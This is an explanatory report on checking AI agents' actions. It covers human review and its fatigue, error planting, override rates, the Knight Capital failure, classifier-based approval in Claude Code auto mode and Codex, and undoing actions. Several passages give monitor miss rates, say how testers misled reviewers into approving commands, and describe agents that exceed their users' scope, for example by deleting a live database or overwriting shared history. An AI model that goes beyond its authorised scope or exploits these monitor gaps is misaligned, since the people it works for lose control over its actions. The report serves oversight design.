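*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of research on people working with AI, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results.

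The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the included papers reported both patterns. People sorted photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

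Most of these experiments used older types of AI, and the average hid a lot of variation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most had given participants no chance to learn from their results. The human–AI combination tended to do somewhat better when participants found out whether they had been right.

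Newer AI has not changed the main pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more encouraging. People in that study improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself.

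Neither meta-analysis shows whether an approval step is worthwhile, because a measure such as accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the insurer's clerks catch 60% of wrong payments and stop 5% of correct ones. Without review, the agent is right on 980 of 1,000 payments. With review, 8 wrong payments go out and the clerks stop 49 correct ones, so the final decision is right on only 943. By the meta-analyses' measures, review has made performance worse. But a wrong payment costs $800 and a needless stop about $20, so review cuts the daily cost of mistakes from $16,000 to $7,380, a saving that more than covers the $2,000 spent on it.

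### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues group remedies under six headings. They recommend using several together, partly because some, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on the judgement of a reviewer who may already be tired.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind |
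| Decision design | People see only decisions that need judgement, and review related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and rejections, and plants known errors |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and learn which errors to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
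| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no targets that reward speed |

Recording a decision before seeing the AI's directly addresses anchoring, and the X-ray study gives this method some indirect support. Participants answered before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students. In the mammography experiment, radiologists rated each scan while seeing the AI's suggestion, and wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by nearly 37 points even among the most experienced. The tasks and participants differed too much to attribute the gap to the order of events alone. Recording a decision first also takes longer, so the insurer might keep it for large or unusual claims.

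The case for decision design rests partly on the 2026 meta-analysis, in which people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Turan's simulation, described earlier, also supported sending people fewer decisions, but it assumed the fatigue that sending fewer decisions is meant to prevent.

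Training has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* tested a simpler step, priming radiologists to take a particular attitude towards the AI, and found no significant difference. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that skills may decline, so regular practice without AI seems a reasonable response, but the results don't show that practice would preserve those skills.

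Shorter sessions may help, since testers in Anthropic's study did worst after 50 requests. No tester took a break and then faced a second planted command, so the study didn't measure how much reviewers recover with rest. The JRC interviews support changing the reviewer's role. Participants who saw themselves as representing their employer were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they wanted to know when an override was appropriate. An employer can fix both problems by writing guidance on when to override and rewarding people who follow it.

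Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their proposals.

The first objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The Parliament Magazine article offers some support for this reply. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which are weak evidence about trained reviewers.

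Mitchell and colleagues think better tools can solve part of the problem, but say that explanations can be wrong, can anchor people's judgment and can't prevent the fatigue of a long session. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations in 2024, while their 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* found that highlighting the areas behind the AI's suggestion roughly halved automation bias, from 36% of the deliberately misleading cases to about 17%, but only six radiologists took part. An insurer should probably improve its screens first, because that is cheap, and then measure whether clerks still tire.

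The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that current safety rules require oversight, and that flexible systems working for people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They add that poor oversight could make the AI worse, because developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it. This risk is plausible, but they have not demonstrated it in practice. A developer could reduce it by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

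### Planting errors

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for drug companies that use AI agents, treats human review as a control that itself needs validating. The most direct method, which Anthropic used, is to put known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers stop. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

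To test its clerks, the insurer might have a manager copy past mistakes, such as duplicate invoices and wrong bank accounts, and change the names and dates. The payment system would put a hidden mark on the copies so that it can block any that a clerk approves. The manager would spread the copies over different clerks and times of day. To count false alarms, someone would recheck the real payments that clerks stop.

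The planted errors should be rare enough to leave the job much as it was. Putting 30 into one day's 1,000 payments would raise the error rate from 2% to nearly 5%, which might make clerks more alert. Three a day would raise it only to 2.3%, but planting 30 would then take ten working days.

Suppose the clerks catch 18 of the 30 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 60%. If they caught 180 out of 300, the interval would narrow to 54% to 65%, but planting 300 errors at three a day takes 100 working days. Detecting fatigue is also slow. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's study, from 17% to 5%, the insurer would need to plant a little over 100 errors early in the shift and as many late in it.

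Planted errors show only how well people catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and they require a known right answer, which may not exist for questions of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company using an AI hiring system may interpret fairness differently from the company that built it. It is then unclear which of the overseer's decisions count as errors. The insurer could still plant pairs of claims that differ only in, say, the claimant's nationality, and see whether clerks treat them alike.

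### Separating skill from caution

A catch rate can be misleading without a false-alarm rate, because a clerk who stops every payment catches every wrong one. Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers tell wrong payments from right ones and how ready they are to stop a payment. It pictures each payment as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, with wrong payments producing more on average. The reviewer stops any payment that exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of payment, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

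d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of payment apart has a d-prime of 0. The table compares two reviewers who each see all 1,000 of the day's payments.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments caught | 60% | 80% |
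| Correct payments stopped | 5% | 20% |
| d-prime | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Wrong payments let through in a day | 8 | 4 |
| Correct payments stopped in a day | 49 | 196 |
| Daily cost of both kinds of mistake | $7,380 | $7,120 |
| Share of all payments stopped | 6.1% | 21.2% |

Reviewer B catches more wrong payments than A because B stops far more payments of both kinds, but B is slightly worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones. B is still a little cheaper for the insurer if each false alarm costs $20, though A would be cheaper at $25. The best arrangement would be for A to stop payments more readily. If A stopped enough to catch 80% of wrong payments, the model predicts a false-alarm rate of about 15% and a daily cost of roughly $6,050. The insurer can ask for this by telling A what each kind of mistake costs. B needs better information or more training to distinguish wrong payments from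 correct ones more reliably.

The model also shows how much a change of threshold can matter when errors are rare. If reviewer A became reluctant to interrupt the work and stopped only 1% of correct payments, A would catch about 33% of wrong ones with the same skill. As a rough comparison, if Anthropic's testers had refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse permission requests, their d-prime would have been about 0.8. That would mean that, besides being reluctant to refuse, they had trouble recognising the danger, most likely because many of them didn't read the request.

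### What override rates can add

An override rate is the share of the system's proposals that reviewers reject or change. It is much easier to collect than a catch rate, because every approval system already records it, but it is hard to interpret. Reviewer A stops 6.1% of payments and catches 12 wrong ones a day. A clerk who stopped 6.1% of payments at random would have the same override rate but catch only about one wrong payment a day.

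Sánchez notes that an override rate near zero may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions, that the system is accurate, that the cases are easy, or that the workflow leaves no real opportunity to disagree. A high rate may mean that reviewers are vigilant, or that they are worn out by too many alerts and dismiss them by habit. Sánchez therefore recommends studying override rates alongside audits of the decisions, and not using the rates alone to judge performance.

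Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in disagreement over time, or for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. If the insurer's agent and mix of claims are the same at 4 p.m. as at 10 a.m. but clerks stop half as many payments, fatigue is a likely explanation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for the measure instead of its purpose. A clerk who knows a low override rate looks bad can raise it by stopping a few harmless payments.

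A rough measurement is enough for some decisions. The test with 30 planted errors gave an interval of 42% to 75% for the insurer's catch rate. At 42%, a $2 review is worthwhile when more than 0.60% of payments are wrong, and at 75% the threshold is 0.33%. The riskier group's error rate of 9.2% is above both thresholds and the other group's 0.2% is below both, so the insurer can already decide to review only the riskier group. Choosing between clerks takes more data. If clerk A caught 18 of 30 planted errors and clerk B caught 24 of 30, the difference could easily be due to chance.

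## Automated validation before an action

Clerks miss wrong payments and probably miss more as the day goes on, so the insurer has good reason to let a program check payments too. A program applies the same test to the thousandth payment as to the first. It can also check actions that happen too fast for a person to approve, which is why US regulators require automated checks in stock trading.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

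A broker with direct access to a US stock exchange must check orders before they leave the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that fall outside set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

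Knight Capital, whose trades made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked some of these checks on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the loss to a software update. Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician updated seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched that code on. The old code no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market.

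In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over that period.

Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the servers, when the orders were still correct. No check compared the orders leaving the servers with those that had come in. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading.

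Human monitoring didn't make up for this. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened and had no limits or alarms. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started the old code there too. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

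The most important missing check would be cheap for the insurer to add and would not need AI. A program already makes a final search for duplicates just before the evening payment file goes to the bank. It could also confirm that each payment matches an approved claim and that the total is below a set limit.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
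|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Allows or blocks actions by tool, command, file or recipient | Actions that are always wrong, such as paying an unregistered garage | Wrong uses of a permitted action |
| Limit on amount or rate | Stops actions above a set size, number or total | Very large mistakes and runaway repetition | A single wrong payment of ordinary size |
| Confinement, or a "sandbox" | Restricts the files, networks and accounts the agent can reach | Attempts to act outside the permitted area | Mistakes inside it |
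| Trial run | Carries out the action on a recoverable copy and reports the effects | Harm that the command's text doesn't reveal | Effects outside the copy |
| Classifier | Uses an AI model to judge whether the user authorised the action | Unrequested actions that no fixed rule describes | Breaches of limits that nobody has stated |

The first three work by fixed rules, so an organisation can predict and audit their behaviour. But many sensible instructions don't fit such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets", which means never saving passwords or keys in the project's history. A permission rule can match a command or a file's location, but it doesn't inspect the file's contents.

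A sandbox can remove most approval decisions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff describe how the company uses its coding agent, Codex. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. However, someone has to configure each new capability, and many tasks need network access that the sandbox blocks.

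Trial runs help when a command's text doesn't reveal its effects, as with the setup script mentioned earlier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command for clearing out old build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and summarizes what happened in a short report. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

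The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a protected file, each paired with an otherwise identical task in which the command was harmless. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of them, while still blocking 84.3% of the destructive ones. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the agent caused harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with the best of six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval at all. Approval typically took about three seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox.

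Wu and colleagues built the paired tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Like the file staging described earlier, a snapshot can't take back anything that has already left the workspace, such as an email or a payment.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode combines several of these checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

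- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run freely. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, though auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
- A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

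The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't read the results of the agent's actions either, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. (A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them.) The classifier therefore lacks some useful context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

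The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Anything it blocks goes to the second, which reasons about the same material before deciding. The second stage can only release actions that the first has blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary use | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
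| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage releases about 810 harmless actions and lets through about one more dangerous one. This is a good trade unless a dangerous action does nearly 800 times as much harm as a false alarm. Most false alarms do little harm, because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. But losing a company's live database could easily do far more harm than 800 retries, so an organisation might reasonably want to use the stricter first stage alone for actions that risk such a loss.

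### How much the error rates establish

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may perform worse on new ones.

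The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%. But they cover only attempts to send data outside, so they help little in estimating how often the classifier would miss other harmful actions, such as an unwanted deletion.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

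Unclear permission caused many more misses in an outside test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with deliberately unclear scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The researchers say that this reflects a different kind of work from Anthropic's tests and does not contradict the 17%.

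A follow-up with newer versions helps explain the high rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 actions that were out of scope according to the answer key. For 132 of these, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read stated the relevant limit. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

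| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, but switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. The agents also behaved better with the limits stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts when they redid all the tasks. The numbers are rough, partly because a checker can judge the same action differently each time. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three separate occasions.

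Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks that were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. Anthropic says auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it made changes. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result.

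### Automatic reviewers at OpenAI and Google

Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, such as contacting a blocked website. In an illustration of 10,000 actions, it reviews 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled it into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

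OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's messages to the user and the results of the agent's actions, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. Google instead limits what the reviewer for its Chrome browser agent can see. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that sees only a summary of the proposed action and none of the web page's unfiltered content, so that a malicious page can't influence it directly. Parker gives no error rates for it.

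In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, showing a checker the results of earlier actions helped only when the checker also had stated limits. Nine models judged actions from all three products using a common procedure. With stated limits, seeing earlier results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, but without them the rate went from 58% to 62%. A checker that knows the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs still needs to find out whose job the agent is cancelling. The tests included no planted instructions in what the checker read, so they don't measure the extra risk of showing it more.

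### Auto mode compared with human approval

Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment, blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%. Unlike the testers, it did equally well early and late in a session. The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode stops clearly dangerous commands more often than people who click through prompts in a test environment. It is weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with careful reviewers, or how it handles actions that are dangerous only because of something the user left unsaid.

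Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

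Users chose their own method instead of being assigned one at random, so this was not an experiment. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have switched to manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, which would make manual sessions look more dangerous even if the two methods worked equally well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. The gap did appear at every level of severity. Auto mode sessions may also have run longer, with more chances to go wrong, which would count in auto mode's favour. The comparison is encouraging, but it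 can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Whether one AI can check another

In auto mode, one Claude model checks another. If the agent misunderstands something, the checker may misunderstand it the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement alone can't show whether two models are both right or have both made the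 same mistake.

Shared errors could make a checker look much better in tests than it is. Suppose the insurer's checker catches 90% of made-up errors. At that rate, it would miss two of the day's 20 wrong payments. But if the agent's real errors are mostly on invoices that similar models also misread, the checker might catch only half of them and miss ten. The insurer should therefore test the checker on mistakes its own agent has made. Auto mode missed more of the real cases than the synthetic ones, but the two sets contained different kinds of action, so this is only weak evidence of shared error.

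A model seems able to usefully check a similar one, contrary to the strongest version of the objection. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, yet stating the limits cut its misses from 80% to 20%. Many of the earlier misses evidently came from missing information. The agent and checker also have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the checker only has to decide whether one action should go ahead.

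People's errors aren't independent of the machine's either. Anthropic's testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it let through (5%). Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would catch more, but a different kind of check may be a better use of effort. For example, a limit on total daily payments works even if every model misreads the same invoice.

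### What is left for people

Automated checks change which decisions are worth reviewing by hand. Suppose a program stops 18 of the insurer's 20 wrong payments, leaving two among about 980. That is an error rate of 0.2%, below the 0.42% at which a $2 review pays for itself. Having clerks approve all the remaining payments would cost about $1,960 a day and save at most $960. The clerks would do more good by working on the rules and the exceptions.

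The tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that writing the rules matters most. Auto mode lets users define which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The insurer might allow the agent to pay only registered garages, only for open claims and only up to the approved estimate. Real rules will work less well than those in the experiment, which were complete because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key.

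People also have to decide how much a small breach matters. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It approved them mostly because they seemed reversible or limited in scope. An insurer might accept that reasoning for a misfiled document but not for a payment $50 over the estimate.

Some exceptions need a person because the checker has blocked an action the user wants. In Codex, a user can approve one blocked action for a single retry, but the checker reviews it again and may block the retry too. Claude Code never approves certain actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

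Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes how engineers at three customers limit their use of auto mode. One at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, and at Garner Health use auto mode for most work but keep control of what it sends to other people. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, so the classifier never evaluates them.

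Finally, the checks themselves need testing. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but they didn't ask what would happen if the order servers malfunctioned. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, Knight had fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. The insurer could avoid a similar gap by regularly running a duplicate payment and an oversized batch through a test copy of its payment system, to confirm that the last check before the bank stops both.

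## Review after an action, compared with validation before it

Once the evening payment file reaches the bank, the insurer can only look for wrong payments and try to get the money back. It can check a sample of payments, watch its overall results for problems, or wait for people to complain. When it finds a mistake, it can sometimes reverse the payment or take another action to make up for it. Reviewing payments afterwards doesn't delay them, and the review can use evidence that didn't exist when the agent proposed the payment. But the harm has often happened by then, and some of it may be permanent.

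### What a sample can find

If a share p of payments is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one wrong payment is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the insurer's error rate of 2%, 50 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 checks. At 50 checks a day and $2 a check, the insurer would reach that number on the third day, at a cost of about $300.

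This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong payment in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, each check has a p × d, or 1.2%, chance of finding one. Fifty checks then have a 45% chance of finding at least one wrong payment, and the insurer needs 249 checks to reach 95%.

Finding out that the agent makes mistakes is much easier than correcting each one. In three days the agent makes about 60 wrong payments, and a sample of 150 contains about three of them. The garages that received the other 57 or so keep money they shouldn't have. To find those payments, the insurer has to work out what went wrong in the sampled cases and search for the same fault elsewhere. If the agent used an outdated price list, the insurer has to find every payment based on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, recommends linking each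 outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited set of actions that need correcting.

The insurer can catch more errors by weighting its sample towards risky payments. If it checks 40 of the riskier 200 and ten of the other 800, the sample contains 3.7 wrong payments on average instead of one. But that is 7.4% of the sample, which greatly overstates the agent's error rate. The insurer can correct for this by counting each payment from the riskier group as five and each of the others as 80. This makes the estimate right on average but unstable, because a single wrong payment among the ten adds 80 to the estimated total. A purely random sample is usually better for measuring the error rate, and a weighted one for getting money back.

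### Outcomes, complaints and appeals

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for software that runs agents' actions, points out that the success or failure of such a system often becomes clear only from its overall results. The insurer might therefore track the average repair cost at each garage, or how many cars come back for the same repair.

Outcome monitoring can be slow and imprecise. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback arrives late, other work may already depend on the mistake. Aggregate figures also don't show which payments were wrong. If the insurer's average payment is $800, the 20 wrong ones make up 2% of the day's spending, and ordinary variation in claims could easily hide them.

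Complaints identify particular cases, but only when somebody has a reason to complain. A garage that receives the same payment twice may keep quiet. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the claimant has a strong reason to object, but first has to learn of the refusal, suspect a mistake and find evidence of it. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims, 30 of the claimants appeal and 24 win. The insurer now has good evidence of a fault, but still owes money to the other 76 claimants.

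Zhu and Cai observe that people affected by an agent may neither have given it the task nor operate it. These people therefore need separate ways to be notified, challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. A legal right to contest a decision does little for a claimant who never learns that an agent made a mistake. Appeals protect claimants best when the insurer tells them why it refused their claims, gives their evidence to someone who can change the decision, and checks other claims for similar mistakes after each successful appeal.

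### GoEX and the case for acting first

Patil and colleagues made an early case for letting agents act before people review their actions. They argue that people often find it much easier to judge the result of an action than the code or command that will produce it. An agent could therefore act without approval if the user can undo the action or has limited the damage it can do.

GoEX offers two ways to undo an action. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command, such as one that deletes a message the agent just posted. For files and databases, the software can test the command and its reverse on a copy. This method is flexible but doesn't guarantee that the reversal will work, so developers can restrict the agent to actions whose reverse commands they have supplied themselves. The second method keeps earlier versions of files, or leaves a database change provisional until the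 user accepts it. This is more reliable, but it takes more storage and computing, and a provisional database change can make other users wait.

For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent's access. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues suggest that someone might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address, but not want it to deal with their bank.

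They also concede that checking the result isn't always best. Tasting a cake is better than checking its recipe, but for an audit report, checking the process may be better. Their paper describes a design and doesn't test whether people judge results more accurately. The Microsoft studies described earlier give some reason for doubt, since participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers in an agent's finished work.

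The result of an insurance payment often doesn't show whether the payment was correct. An hour after a payment, the clerk can see that the garage has $800, but this doesn't show whether the policy covered the repair. Later review has an advantage over validation beforehand only once new evidence appears, such as a second invoice for the same work or a customer whose car is still damaged.

### What an agent can undo

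Rollback restores an earlier state, such as when a user brings back the previous version of a file. A compensating action leaves the original action in place and makes up for its effects, such as when the insurer asks a garage to return a payment.

The method comes from databases. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that can reverse its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to agents. An agent needs a compensating tool for each action and the right inputs for that tool, such as the booking number when cancelling a builder's visit. *POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems that build on this approach. SagaLLM plans the compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken so a separate "Undo Agent"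 can reverse them.

How much an agent can undo depends heavily on who else is involved. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can reliably reverse. They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or organisation responsible for the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help.
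- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The insurer has good records of its payments, but a payment to a garage does not meet the other two conditions. The garage already has the money and has to agree to return it.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% only read data. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) fell into the least reversible class. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they describe the tools available, not how often agents use them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, 75 matched and 67 seemed to overstate reversibility. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests that people can easily disagree about what counts as reversible.

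Undoing one mistake can cause another. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked if the changes were in separate paragraphs but not if they overlapped. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created could also remove a row that someone had added later. The database then looked the same as before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a simple comparison.

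As *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains, software can always remove recent material from an agent's context, but it can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. Restoring one without the other is risky. For example, if the insurer restores the agent's context to a point before it made a payment and keeps no separate record of the payment, the agent may pay again.

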